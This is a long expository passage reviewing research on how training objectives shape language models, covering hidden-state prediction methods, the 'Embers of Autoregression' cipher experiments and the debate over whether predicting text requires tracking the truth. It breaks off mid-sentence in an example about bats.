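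Multi-token training can help when a model must plan before it writes. Nagarajan, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Roll the dice & look before you leap*, tested this with small artificial tasks. In one, a model learns from sequences that name two children and then their parent, and must produce new valid combinations. It would be easiest to choose the parent first and then two of its children, but the parent comes last in the sequence.

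With teacher forcing, a next-token model has both children in its context when it predicts the parent, so it can look up the answer without planning it. The alternative tested was teacherless training, in which the model has to predict the whole sequence without receiving the correct earlier tokens, so its hidden states need to carry a plan for the entire answer.

Nagarajan and colleagues measured the share of outputs that were valid, different from each other and absent from the training data. Teacherless training of a 2-billion-parameter model increased this share and reduced copying from the training data on all four tasks. The model also learned the tasks with next-token training, but less well from the same data. The researchers designed the tasks as rough abstractions of activities such as wordplay, so the size of the advantage in ordinary writing is unknown.

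### The Belief State Transformer

Hu and colleagues proved that a perfect next-token predictor need not have a belief state in its final hidden state, and they designed the Belief State Transformer to guarantee one. One of its encoders processes the beginning of a text from left to right, and the other processes the end from right to left. The model uses one state from each to predict the token just after the beginning and the token just before the end. Training repeats this for many combinations of beginnings and ends.

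Sometimes the end is empty, and the model has to predict the last token of the text from the beginning alone. In the language with two texts, ACA and BCB, the state after "A" must then indicate that the last token is A, and the state after "B" that it is B, so the model can no longer merge the two states.

The same reasoning covers longer texts. One can start with only the state for the beginning, predict the last token, use that token to help predict the one before it, and continue backwards until the whole future is filled in. The state for the beginning must therefore contain enough information to generate every possible future with the right probability.

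This guarantee takes a lot of extra compute, because training needs a second transformer. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers* left the method out of its largest experiments for this reason. On Countdown, a puzzle where the model must combine given numbers with arithmetic to reach a target, the Belief State Transformer solved 42.3% of the test problems, compared with 33.1% for an ordinary next-token model.

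### Predicting the next hidden state

Next-latent prediction aims for the same guarantee at lower cost. A small additional network receives the current hidden state and the true next token, and tries to predict the transformer's next hidden state. The loss has three parts:

loss = next-token loss + λ₁ × error in the predicted hidden state + λ₂ × KL divergence

The error is roughly the squared difference when the difference is small and the absolute difference when it is large. The KL divergence compares the token probabilities the output head computes from the predicted hidden state with those it computes from the real one. The weights λ₁ and λ₂ set how much each part counts. Training treats the real next state as fixed, to discourage the model from making its states trivially easy to predict, for instance by making them all the same. After training, developers can discard the additional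 network.

According to the accompanying theorem, if a model perfectly predicts both the next token and its own next hidden state, its hidden state is a belief state. The proof alternates the two predictions, using the current state to predict the next token, then that token to predict the next state, and so on to the end of the text.

Suppose again that a model gives "A" and "B" the same hidden state in the language of ACA and BCB. After C, the small network receives the same input in both cases. But the correct next states differ, since one must predict A and the other B, so the network gets at least one wrong. Merging the two states now raises the loss one position before it would otherwise matter.

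In a real transformer, the final hidden state almost surely contains enough information to be a belief state already, so in practice the new loss changes the format of that information. The model has to store the relevant information in the hidden state in a form that a small network can update, and can no longer rely entirely on looking it up later through attention.

The researchers tested this on random taxi routes through Manhattan. Vafa's team had found tangled street maps in models trained on the same kind of data. All the models in the new test except the ordinary next-token model predicted eight steps ahead.

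| Training objective | Valid routes | Valid routes with forced detours | Same continuation from the same place | Effective dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Next token | 97.0% | 85% | 0.65 | 160 |
| Several tokens | 98.1% | 95% | 0.64 | 58 |
| Next hidden state | 98.7% | 95% | 0.71 | 53 |

The fourth column shows how often a model gave identical continuations for two routes that had reached the same intersection and had the same destination. The last column estimates how many dimensions the hidden states effectively used. Next-latent prediction did best overall, but plain multi-token prediction achieved nearly the same reduction in dimensions and the same robustness to detours. The clearest advantage of predicting hidden states over multi-token prediction was that the model treated different routes to the same place more alike.

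The pattern was similar on Countdown. With a horizon of one step, next-latent prediction solved 54.8% of the problems and multi-token prediction solved 39.2%. With eight steps, they solved 58.7% and 57.3%, respectively. Next-latent prediction seems to achieve with a short horizon much of what multi-token prediction achieves only with a long one.

On children's stories, linear probes predicted tokens up to 20 positions ahead more accurately from the next-latent model than from any other model, and the next-latent model predicted the next token as well as the ordinary next-token model did. The gains on general text were small. At 1.3 billion parameters, the best next-latent model averaged 59.2% on standard benchmarks, compared with 58.8% for the next-token model.

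### Predicting the next token's meaning

*NITP* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes next implicit token prediction, which trains the hidden state to predict another hidden state. A small network transforms the final-layer state at one position, and the result is trained to point in the same direction as an early-layer state at the next position. The loss is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two vectors, so it is zero when they point the same way.

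Early-layer states depend on context, so the target for "bank" can differ between a sentence about money and one about a river. An ordinary next-token model must give "bank" the right probability in both sentences, but its final state need not encode which sense is coming. The new objective rewards the model for encoding the sense. It doesn't directly require the model to encode anything about tokens beyond the next one.

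The argument for the method concerns directions in which the hidden state can move without much affecting the next-token loss. Near a good match, the new loss adds a penalty for moving the state in any direction that changes its angle to the target:

added penalty ≈ λ × (size of the movement)² / (2 × length of the state²)

This derivation leaves out the small transforming network and assumes the match is already close. That assumption held in the largest model, where the loss fell to about 0.04, an average cosine of about 0.96. But the next token is uncertain, so an average cosine that high is only possible if the likely targets already point in similar directions. Much of the match may therefore come from what most early-layer states share, and less from the particular token's meaning.

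With about 2% more training computation, the method raised the score of a 9-billion-parameter model by 5.7 percentage points on MMLU-Pro, a difficult test of knowledge and reasoning.

A target can also cover a group of tokens. In their *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026), the Intern-NCP Team averaged the hidden states over each fixed-length group of tokens and trained the model to predict the next average as well as the next token. The team calls these averages concepts, although they need not match ideas a person would recognise. To predict them, the model has to represent the general content of the coming group before the individual tokens are available.

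The resulting model reached the final loss of OLMo 3 7B after 51.3% of the training tokens, but it was larger, with 8.9 billion parameters, and had a different architecture. Compared with an ordinary model of equal size, it came close to the same loss with 85% of the computation, which is a fairer estimate of the gain.

### Next-token prediction as a joint-embedding objective

Objectives that predict hidden states share a mathematical form with one that predicts tokens, though they look very different. *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs* (Balestriero and LeCun, October 2026) sets this out. A joint-embedding predictive architecture, or JEPA, learns from pairs of related inputs, such as two photographs of one scene. One part of its loss brings the vectors for a pair together, and another keeps the inputs from all getting the same vector.

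Let h be the final hidden state, w the output vector of the true next token, and wᵥ the output vector of each token v in the vocabulary. The next-token loss is then:

−log p(next token | context) = −h · w + log Σ exp(h · wᵥ)

The first term on the right falls as the hidden state aligns with the true token's vector. The second rises if the hidden state aligns with every token's vector, so it keeps the model from giving every token a high score. The equation is exact because it is just the softmax function written out. In this sense, the context and its next token are the related pair.

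Balestriero and LeCun use the comparison to explain why language models should represent an author's wording as well as the scene the text describes. A passage and its continuation share a writer, a style and a vocabulary, all of which help predict the next token. Two independent descriptions of a photograph share only its content, so a model trained to match them can ignore their wording.

That explanation is heuristic, as they acknowledge. Their theorem about wording assumes a single encoder and a different kind of loss, so it doesn't apply to next-token prediction. They also present as heuristic their suggestion that contexts followed by the same token act as pairs too. The abstract's statement that next-token prediction "is a JEPA" therefore goes further than the proposition, which establishes only that the two share a form.

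Their experiments support the prediction about wording. They trained text models on captions of photographs, using the same network for each objective, and estimated how much of the text representation the photograph explained, rather than the wording. In the 32 strongest directions, the photograph's share was 0.80 for a model that matched different captions of the same photograph and 0.61 for a next-token model.

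The matching model had an advantage because its training showed which captions described the same photograph. The researchers gave a next-token model the same information by training it on two captions of the same photograph in sequence, but its agreement with an image model barely changed. Having the information in the training text was not enough unless the objective also rewarded the model for using it.

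### How far representations converge

Evidence also suggests that models with very different objectives come to represent things in similar ways. Huh and colleagues reported that the representations of language and vision models become more alike as the models grow. They proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which holds that both converge on a shared statistical model of reality. If this is right, the objective should matter less in larger models.

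Balestriero and LeCun measured how similarly image and text models represent 1,024 images and their accompanying texts. They found each item's ten nearest neighbours in the image model and in the text model, then counted the overlap. Chance would give about 1%. Qwen2.5 reached 12.5% with 3 billion parameters and 15.4% with 72 billion. Their own text model, with only 109 million parameters, reached 18.4% by learning from several descriptions of each image.

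The overlap for a large language model is about 15 times what chance would give, so there is some convergence. But this is only one or two neighbours out of ten, and the much smaller model's higher score suggests that the choice of objective still matters. The measure is strict, because two models could share broad categories and still differ in which ten items are closest.

The findings of Voita's team are compatible with this because their 2019 study compared hidden states at individual tokens, layer by layer, while the image comparison uses one vector for a whole text. Two models could arrange texts by subject in much the same way and still differ at the token "cat", where one has to predict "sat" and the other has to restore "cat".

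The small models of 2026 are a poor test of convergence because they had only two hidden layers and were trained on an artificial language with much less shared structure than ordinary text. Their near-zero correlation shows that different objectives can produce very different arrangements, but not that they will do so in large models trained on varied text.

Convergence is most plausible for properties that help predict nearly any target, such as the subject of a text or the kind of thing a word refers to. If a masked model or even an image model arranges these properties in a certain way, there is some reason to expect a similar arrangement in a next-token model. There is much less reason to expect the same information at the same token or layer, where the 2019 study found that the largest differences between objectives were systematic.

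## Predicting a model's behaviour from its training objective

A training objective shapes what a model does as well as what its hidden states contain. In *Embers of Autoregression*, McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023) argue that researchers can use the objective to predict a model's mistakes before running any tests. They describe the problem the model was trained to solve, work out which strategies would solve it well, and then look for traces of those strategies when the model is used for other tasks. They call this the teleological approach, from the Greek *telos* (goal).

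Biologists reason the same way. Clark's nutcrackers store thousands of seeds a year and need to find them again, so we would expect them to remember places well. They do better on spatial memory tests than scrub jays, a related species that depends much less on stored seeds. A trait that evolved for one purpose can also cause trouble in new circumstances. The mammalian body evolved for walking on four legs, and humans, who walk on two, are prone to back pain.

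McCoy and colleagues expected language models to have similar weaknesses. They describe the problem a model is trained to solve by its training task, training text and architecture. The models they studied were transformers trained to predict what comes next in internet text.

### Why a text predictor leans towards probable answers

The main example is the shift cipher, which moves each letter a fixed number of places along the alphabet. Rot-13 moves letters 13 places, and members of puzzle forums use it to hide hints. Each message has exactly one correct decoding, so how common the decoded sentence is in ordinary text should not matter.

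Bayes' rule suggests why it might matter to a language model anyway:

P(answer | input) = P(input | answer) × P(answer) / P(input)

The prior, P(answer), is how probable the answer is as a piece of text. The likelihood, P(input | answer), is how well the answer fits the coded message. For a perfect decoder, the likelihood is zero for every answer except the right one, so the prior makes no difference. A real model's estimates are imperfect, so some wrong answers have a small likelihood, and a high enough prior can make one of them more probable than the right answer.

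In one test, the correct decoding said that some names "were chanted for security reasons", and GPT-4 wrote "changed" instead of "chanted". In rot-13 the two words are "punagrq" and "punatrq", which differ by a single letter. Suppose that the model's likelihood favours "chanted" by 450 to 1, but the sentence with "changed" is 1,000 times more probable as text. With these invented numbers:

odds of "chanted" against "changed" = 450 × 1/1,000 = 0.45

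The model then gives "changed" a probability of about 69%, despite strong evidence for "chanted". If the message had said "changed", equally strong evidence for that word would have put the odds at 450,000 to 1 in its favour.

Bayes' rule holds for any set of probabilities, so it can't by itself show that models make this kind of mistake. The argument also assumes that a model estimates the prior better than the likelihood. That is plausible, because nearly all training text helps a model learn which sentences are probable, while only examples of ciphers help it learn to decode them.

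McCoy and colleagues derive three predictions from the training objective. Models should be more accurate when the correct answer is probable text, because an answer's prior probability matters whenever a model is uncertain. They should also do better on common tasks than on equally simple rare ones, because a model's likelihood estimates are noisier when it has had few examples to learn from. For example, the rot-13 cipher is over 100 times more common online than rot-12, so models face far more training pressure to learn it. Finally, models should sometimes do better when the input is probable text, but this effect should be weaker because neural networks can usually handle new inputs that resemble familiar ones.

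### The original experiments

The 2023 paper tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The published version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024), added Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. All five models are now old, and the numbers are of historical interest.

The researchers used sentences at three levels of probability. The most probable came from a news site. For the second set, another model replaced some of the words in these sentences with unlikely but grammatical ones. For the least probable set, the researchers shuffled the words of the altered sentences. For example, "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" became "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" and then "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" Most conditions had 100 examples. The table gives some of GPT-4's scores.

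| What varied | Task | More probable or common | Less probable or common |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer | Decoding rot-13 | 51% | 13% |
| Answer | Reversing a list of words | 97% | 53% |
| Answer | Swapping each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | 83% | 2% |
| Input | Encoding into rot-13 | 21% | 11% |
| Task | Translating into Pig Latin | 42% | 23% |

When the researchers changed one word in a sentence but kept it grammatical, as with "chanted", GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 produced the more probable sentence more often than the correct one. A model might correct shuffled sentences because they look like errors, as a helpful editor would, but these sentences had no grammatical error to correct. Probability also affected how well models counted the words in a list, where the answer is just a number. Their accuracy often jumped at multiples of ten, which are more frequent in text than the numbers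 around them.

GPT-4 was much better at decoding shift ciphers that are common in web text. In a large sample of that text, the most common shifts were 1, 3 and 13. GPT-4 decoded at least half of the messages that used these shifts, and fewer than 3% of those that used any other. When it failed, it often produced a well-known quotation. For example, it decoded one message with a shift of 10 as "To be or not to be" and the lines that follow. We would expect this kind of error if the model had hardly any usable evidence and fell back on its prior.

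Models also did better at sorting words in alphabetical order than in reverse, and at forming acronyms from the first letters of words than from the second letters. Several could multiply a number by 9/5 and add 32, which converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, but did poorly when asked to multiply by 7/5 and add 31.

As predicted, the probability of the input usually had little effect. The exception was a task in which models had to give a public figure's birthday. No general rule connects a name to a date, so a model must learn each birthday separately.

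### What a reward changes

All five models had gone through post-training, but McCoy and colleagues left it out of their analysis because next-token prediction takes up most of training. Leaving it out is harder to justify for models that developers train extensively with rewards.

*Language Models that Think, Chat Better* (2025) sets out the two main kinds of reward training. In both, the model writes its own answers, and training adjusts it to increase:

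the average of r(prompt, answer), over the answers the model writes

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, the reward r comes from another model trained to predict which answers people prefer. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program checks the answer and might give a reward of 1 if the answer matches the known solution and 0 if not. *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning* (2025) notes that every token in an answer then receives the same reward, whereas next-token training scores each token separately.

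Rewarding a model for correct answers changes which behaviour is best. In the earlier example where writers put "mat" 80% of the time and "sofa" 20%, the ideal next-token predictor matches those frequencies, but if a checker accepts only "mat", the model should ideally write "mat" every time. A cipher checker likewise gives "changed" no credit for being the more natural word. The teleological approach therefore predicts that rewards for correct answers should weaken a model's preference for probable text.

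We can expect some of the preference to survive reward training for two reasons. First, reward training starts from the parameters that next-token training produced. Second, it can reinforce only answers that the model writes. Suppose a model makes 64 attempts at each message. If it decodes a message correctly 30% of the time, it will almost certainly succeed at least once. If it does so 0.1% of the time, it has only a 6% chance of producing any correct answer to reinforce. The model rarely decodes messages with improbable answers correctly, so those messages provide the least training signal.

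### OpenAI's o1

*When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (McCoy, Yao and colleagues, 2024) repeats most of the same tests on an early version of o1. OpenAI used reinforcement learning to train o1 to work through a problem in a chain of thought before answering. OpenAI hid the chain of thought but reported its length in tokens, which gave the researchers a second measure of difficulty.

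o1's accuracy still depended on how probable the answer was. On rot-13, it decoded 92% of the messages with the most probable answers and 47% of those with the least probable. It was much more accurate than GPT-4, but its gap of 45 percentage points was no smaller than GPT-4's 38. On all four tasks that varied the answer's probability, o1 also tended to use more reasoning tokens when the answer was improbable.

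The effect of task frequency shrank much more. On five pairs of common and rare tasks, o1 scored about the same on both tasks in each pair. Since many of these scores were near 100%, the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1 sorted the list much better in alphabetical order than in reverse. It also decoded rot-13 better than rot-12 when the answers were less probable, but decoded both about equally well when the answers were highly probable.

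Even when its accuracy was nearly equal, o1 sometimes used more tokens on a rare task than on a common one. It formed acronyms from first letters with 100% accuracy and from second letters with 99.9%, but used far more tokens for the second letters. It also used many more tokens for rot-12 than for rot-13. For the other three pairs of common and rare tasks, it used almost the same number of tokens on both.

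McCoy and colleagues suggest two possible causes of o1's remaining bias towards probable answers. The model may drift towards probable text as it writes its chain of thought. It may also compare several lines of reasoning and select one that leads to a plausible-looking answer. The researchers could not check either explanation because o1's reasoning was hidden.

### Later reasoning models

Musawi and Lu (2025), in *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, used shift ciphers on English words and nonsense words such as "rakibo" to test models whose reasoning is visible. GPT-4o, which had no special training for reasoning, is the baseline. The table shows how often it got the entire answer right on the 25 texts in each condition.

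| GPT-4o's task | Shift of 3 | Shift of 6 | Shift of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Decoding to English words | 100% | 80% | 68% |
| Decoding to nonsense words | 28% | 40% | 32% |
| Encoding English words | 64% | 0% | 0% |
| Encoding nonsense words | 4% | 0% | 4% |

Both effects appeared when the text was English, but the common shift of 3 gave no advantage in decoding when the answer was nonsense. GPT-4o wrote out its letter substitutions when decoding a message but not when encoding one, which probably explains much of the difference between the two tasks.

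The reasoning model QwQ-32B did slightly better than an ordinary model of the same size at encoding English words. It got 20% correct for a shift of 3 and 8% for shifts of 6 and 9. When decoding nonsense, it repeatedly flagged its results as possibly wrong because they were not English, and it ran out of tokens before giving a final answer. DeepSeek-R1 also flagged its results for this reason on the one nonsense message that Musawi and Lu tried, but it decoded the message correctly. It failed in all five attempts to encode the original text again.

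These doubts support the idea that o1 compares possible answers by how plausible they look. The preference for probable text can persist as a check that is usually sensible, because someone decoding a real message has good reason to doubt a result that makes no sense. In this test, however, the nonsensical result was correct.

Reasoning models have also improved on rare ciphers. Atbash, which swaps the first letter of the alphabet with the last, the second with the second to last, and so on, is as simple as a shift cipher but less common in text. *Benchmarking Large Language Models for Cryptanalysis and Side-Channel Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that the reasoning model o4-mini did much better than GPT-4o, particularly on Atbash, and attributed this to better generalisation. But Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a non-reasoning model, did better still, so training for reasoning is not the only way to reduce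 the effect of a cipher's rarity.

Better instructions can help too. *Strategy-Induct* (2026) describes a method for generating prompts that state an explicit strategy for a task. The prompts improved decoding most for uncommon shifts, and they also helped weaker reasoning models such as o3-mini at its low setting. They may have helped by explaining how to continue from "a" after reaching "z". If so, the models already had much of the ability that rare shifts require but did not use it when given only the short question.

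The newest models in these cipher tests date from 2025, so the size of the effects in the much stronger models of late 2026 is unknown.

### Familiar problems with a changed rule

Other researchers test whether a model falls back on a familiar answer when the problem is changed. *Rethinking RL Evaluation* (2025) gave reward-trained models mathematics problems with unusual rules. One rule put addition and subtraction before multiplication and division, so 2 + 3 × 4 would be 20. A model given this rule ignored it and used the standard order. Accuracy fell from 74.8% to 41.2% for a 7-billion-parameter model and from 64.2% to 36.0% for a 3-billion-parameter model.

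Those results show that the preference for familiar answers survived reward training, but not whether the preference became weaker. *From Shortcuts to Reasoning* (2026) helps answer that by comparing models trained with rewards to models trained to imitate examples. Both kinds had been trained on questions about what characters in a story think or want. The researchers then changed a few words in each story, such as "like" to "dislike", to reverse the right answer. Accuracy fell by 17.1% and 14.1% in two tests of the imitation-trained models, and by 7.9% and 4.7% in the corresponding tests of the reward-trained models. The researchers attributed most of the reward-trained models' remaining errors to rewrites that had left the right answer unclear.

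One would expect this from the two objectives. Training on examples uses the same loss as next-token prediction, so any cue that makes the example answer more probable lowers the loss, even a misleading one. Training on a reward can also reinforce a misleading cue if the cue usually leads to the right answer, but it gives the model more opportunity to find its own method.

*BrainBench* (2026) reports similar failures on short puzzles about everyday life. For example, walking is usually a sensible way to get somewhere nearby, but not if you are going to a car wash to have your car washed. Models averaged 40% on puzzles with a hidden physical constraint like this. The benchmark's explanation is that models default to the answer that would be right in most similar-sounding situations. This explanation fits the Bayesian account, but it came after the results, so it is weaker evidence than a prediction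 that McCoy and colleagues made in advance and checked against frequencies in web text.

### How much changes inside the model

None of these tests shows whether reward training creates new representations or changes how a model uses those it already has. *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When* (2025) takes the second view. It sorts the sentences in a model's reasoning into categories such as checking an earlier step, confirming a result and planning the next step. If the paper is right, next-token training already gives a model the ability to do these things, and reward training mainly teaches it when to do them.

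A model can keep its earlier organisation after further training. The diffusion model Dream, for example, still resembled the next-token model it started from. But later training can also overwrite information. When researchers fine-tuned the planet model to predict forces, its later layers lost information about distance. This fine-tuning used examples rather than rewards and covered a narrow task, so it shows only that such losses are possible. A researcher who finds a feature in a base model should therefore check for it again after post-training.

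### The data or the loss

McCoy and colleagues expect any system that models the distribution of text to favour probable word sequences, and any system that learns from statistics to do better on common tasks. They do not claim that these effects are unique to next-token prediction. A masked model or a diffusion model trained on the same text would probably show both effects.

The experiments by McCoy and colleagues show that training affected the models' behaviour, but not whether the objective or the text was responsible. Researchers could train several models on the same text with different objectives, as in the studies of hidden states. They could also keep next-token prediction and add enough rot-12 messages to the training text to match the number of rot-13 messages. If models then decoded both equally well, the original difference in performance would have come from the data. Either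 result would be compatible with McCoy and colleagues' method, because they include the training text in their description of the problem. The result would matter more for their choice of the word "autoregression", which refers to predicting each token from those before it.

Musawi and Lu attribute similar results to contamination, meaning that models have memorised training text that helps them on the test. This is hard to rule out for the original experiments because the most probable sentences came from a public news site, so models may have seen them word for word. The researchers created the less probable sentences themselves. But memorising whole sentences can't explain why models count more accurately to multiples of ten.

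Different models can also learn different solutions to the same objective. A model could reduce its loss on shift ciphers by memorising common shifts or by learning a method that works for every shift. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts that GPT-4 almost always got wrong, although both learned by next-token prediction. The Bayesian argument predicts the direction of an error, but not its size or which method a model will learn.

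A November 2026 study measured these differences more directly. Cheng, Griffiths and Snell (2026), in *Revealing the Biases of Large Language Models By Inferring Prior Distributions*, gave three small models random strings of letters and asked which shift had produced them. Random strings contain no evidence for any shift, so a model's answers should reflect only its prior. The researchers modelled its preferences as:

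observed log odds = prior log odds + evidence from the prompt + noise

When the prompt gives no evidence, the estimate of the prior is essentially the average log odds over many strings. All three models had clear preferences among the shifts. Two versions of Google's Gemma 3 favoured a few small shifts, and the larger one strongly favoured a single shift, which may be because Caesar's shift of 3 is famous. Llama 3.2 spread its probability more widely and gave more of it to large shifts.

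Models with the same kind of objective can therefore have quite different priors. But the test may partly measure which numbers a model tends to write. Small numbers are common in text, so a model might answer with a small number even if it has no expectations about ciphers.

### Predictions that fade

Many of the failures that McCoy and colleagues reported have become less severe. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on nearly every task, and asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on ciphers. A version that could run code did much better on these tasks. McCoy and colleagues reply that they predicted some tasks would be harder than others, not that any would be impossible. Larger models and better prompts raised accuracy, but the differences between tasks remained. The researchers count the success of code as support for their approach, because a program applies the same steps to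 any cipher shift or sentence.

Comparative predictions can be hard to refute. If a model does equally well on a common and a rare task, a researcher can make both harder until a difference appears, or count reasoning tokens instead. The o1 study did both. It also reported the three pairs of tasks for which the number of tokens hardly differed, which counts against a general effect. A stricter test would specify the difficulty and the measure beforehand.

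People who use models also need to know how large an effect is. In 2024, McCoy and colleagues advised caution about using models for rare tasks. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2026) reported that an OpenAI reasoning model solved a famous open problem in mathematics in May 2026. No one had written the solution before, so the model could not have relied on having seen it often. This is consistent with rare tasks being harder, but it shows that rarity alone is now a poor guide to what a model can't do.

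It is also unclear how specific these effects are to language models. People also find probable sentences easier to process, and sometimes do better on a task they have practised than on a similar new one. McCoy and colleagues suspect that people are less sensitive to probability than language models are, partly because a person can apply an explicit rule to a shift cipher of any size, but they did not test people on the same tasks.

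### Function and development

Rofin and colleagues use "teleological" differently. They apply it to the usual way of explaining a feature in interpretability research, which is by the part the feature plays in the trained model's computation. They contrast this with a developmental explanation, which identifies the training signals that produced the feature.

A representation's role in a prediction doesn't always explain why the model has it. For example, a model can encode Othello squares even when they don't affect the next move, and only the way training shaped the model explains why it does so.

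McCoy and colleagues explain a model's behaviour by the goal of its training, so their approach concerns the whole system rather than the role of one feature. It is quick to apply because it requires only a description of the training and well-chosen test questions. But someone reasoning only from the goal of predicting the next move would not expect an Othello model to encode squares that don't affect that move. McCoy and colleagues accept that not every property of a model will follow from its training goal, and note that explanations of this kind can also mislead in biology.

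A developmental account can identify such by-products, but a full one requires repeating the training run, which is rarely affordable for a large model.

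## Whether predicting text requires tracking the truth

McCoy and colleagues reason from the training objective to the mistakes a model is likely to make. Other people start from the same objective and reach a much larger conclusion, that language models know nothing about the world. Their argument usually runs like this:

1. Training teaches a language model only to predict tokens.
2. Predicting tokens does not require tracking what is true.
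3. So a language model does not know or believe anything about the world.

The conclusion follows only if a model learns nothing beyond what its training requires. Othello models are a counterexample to that premise, since they encode the state of squares that don't affect the next move. Defending the conclusion therefore takes a stronger claim, that text alone can't teach a model about the world, however well the model predicts the text.

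### Learning from form alone

*Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) defines form as anything observable in language, such as marks on a page, and meaning as the relation between a form and something outside language, above all what the speaker intends to communicate. A model trained on text receives only the forms, so the paper concludes that predicting strings "cannot in principle lead to learning of meaning", no matter how much text is added.

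In their best-known illustration, two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and type to each other over an undersea cable. A clever octopus taps the cable, learns to predict B's replies, then cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. But when A describes a coconut catapult and asks for suggestions, the octopus can only reply with something like "Cool idea, great job!", because it has never connected the words "rope" and "coconut" to any object. When a bear attacks and A asks how to make a weapon out of sticks, the octopus cannot give any useful advice.

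A second example doesn't require the model to be creative. Suppose a model trains on all the well-formed Java code on GitHub, but never receives a program's inputs and outputs. Bender and Koller argue that it could not run a program, because the code doesn't contain information about what running it does. They accept that real code includes unit tests, which pair inputs with expected outputs, but count these as partial grounding (a link to something beyond form) for a learner built to recognise them.

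Bender and Koller write about meaning rather than belief, but their argument would apply to belief too. If nothing in a model connects to goldfish, the model cannot have beliefs about goldfish, true or false.

The argument covers only systems trained purely to predict strings. In 2019, GPT-2 answered the plea about the bear with "You're not going to get away with this!" Today's assistants do far better, but they have also had post-training, so their success doesn't directly refute the argument. Their success does show that a system can learn most of what it needs for such a conversation from text.

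### Truth as a means to prediction

The philosophers Benjamin Levinstein and Daniel Herrmann, in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that tracking the truth can be a good way to predict text, even if truth isn't part of the objective. Similarly, natural selection favours nutcrackers that leave more offspring, and a nutcracker that correctly remembers where it hid its seeds will leave more.

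Arithmetic is a clear case where tracking the truth helps a language model predict text. There are 8,100 ways to multiply one two-digit number by another, and 810,000 for three-digit numbers. A model could memorise every answer, but a method that calculates the product would predict nearly all of them with far fewer parameters. Similarly, every turn in the taxi routes through Manhattan follows a real street, so a model that tracks the real map predicts the routes better.

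In text like this, the second premise is false, or at least badly misleading. A fact influences training wherever it determines what people write. But people also write false things, and a model has to predict those too.

### Inferring meaning from what people leave out

People rarely write "I have two cats. I don't have a cat", because the sentences contradict each other. They have little reason to write "I have two cats. I have a cat", because the second sentence adds nothing. A model that predicts which sentences follow others could therefore learn something about their meaning.

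*Entailment Semantics Can Be Extracted from an Ideal Language Model* (Merrill, Warstadt and Linzen, 2022) proves a version of this for entailment. One sentence entails another if the second is true in every situation where the first is. The simplest version of the theorem assumes that speakers pick at random from the sentences they believe.

Suppose equal numbers of speakers have no cats, one cat and two cats. At each step, a speaker either stops or truthfully says "I have no cats", "I have a cat" (meaning at least one) or "I have two cats". A speaker with two cats then has three options, each with probability 1/3, and a speaker with one cat has two, each with probability 1/2.

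| Already said | Probability of repeating it | Probability of saying the other cat sentence |
|---|---|---|
| I have two cats | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| I have a cat | 0.43 | 0.13 |

After "I have two cats", the two probabilities are equal, which by the theorem happens exactly when the first sentence entails the second. After "I have a cat", they differ, because some speakers who say this have only one cat. Someone who knew the correct probabilities could work out the entailment without any experience of cats.

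Real speakers don't choose true sentences at random. The more realistic version assumes speakers who try to be informative and brief, as the philosopher Paul Grice proposed. For sentences x and y, the test is then:

score = log p(x, y) − log p(x, end) − log p(y, y) + log p(y, end)

Here "end" means the text stops. The score is zero exactly when x entails y, because y is then as redundant after x as after itself.

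The proof requires an ideal model, and Merrill and colleagues doubted that ordinary training would produce a good enough one. The score depends on p(y, y), the probability that someone writes the same sentence twice in a row. This hardly ever happens, so a model can estimate it badly with almost no increase in its cross-entropy loss. Counting sentences in a corpus instead of using a model would require about 10 billion sentences to test four-word sentences, and about 10¹⁷ to test ten-word ones.

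Merrill, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?*, then tried the test on real models, including GPT-2 and Llama 2. It detected entailment well above chance on several standard datasets, but entailed sentences tended to be more likely continuations, where the theory predicts they should be less likely. Models with a lower loss per byte generally showed this reversed pattern more strongly. But for sentences that tested "and" and "or", the predicted direction worked better.

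The assumption that speakers avoid redundancy seems to be the weak point. In books, news, reviews and other text, between 0.24% and 1.88% of sentences stated only what the five sentences before them already entailed. If speakers avoided redundancy, at most about 0.001% of sentences would do this. People repeat themselves, for instance when they explain something.

These results count against the claim that text carries no information about meaning, if meaning includes how sentences relate to one another. They don't address the relation between words and things that Bender and Koller had in mind, and they don't show which sentences are true. The 2022 theorem assumes that speakers say what they believe, and Merrill and colleagues note that those beliefs can be false.

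### A myth and its correction

Many people believe that a goldfish's memory lasts only seconds, when in fact it can last for months. Suppose a corpus contains 1,000 texts with the words "A goldfish's memory lasts for", and that they continue as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Kind of text | Continues with "seconds" | Continues with "months" |
|---|---|---|
| Casual | 760 | 40 |
| Scientific | 40 | 160 |

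A model that always gave "months" a probability of 0.99 would be right about goldfish, but its average loss would be 3.69 nats. A model that gave "seconds" a probability of 0.8 in both casual and scientific texts would have an average loss of 0.50 nats. A model that could tell the two kinds of text apart and adjust its probabilities would have a loss of 0.20 nats on casual texts and 0.50 on scientific ones, or 0.26 on average.

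So the best predictor has to represent the myth, the correction and the signs of which kind of text it has been given. Using those signs lowers the loss by 0.24 nats at this position. Marking "months" as the true answer doesn't lower it further, because the truth about goldfish is the same in all 1,000 texts and can't help distinguish them.

A model can pick up the truth only through how the truth affects what people write. If goldfish really did forget everything within seconds, but people had written exactly the same texts, training on those texts would produce the same model.

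There are such differences, and they extend across topics. Bats are not blind, though many people think they are. Suppose that 80% of scientific texts and 5% of casual ones get this right, as with the goldfish. A fifth of all texts are scientific, so after a text says that bats can see, the probability that it is scientific is:

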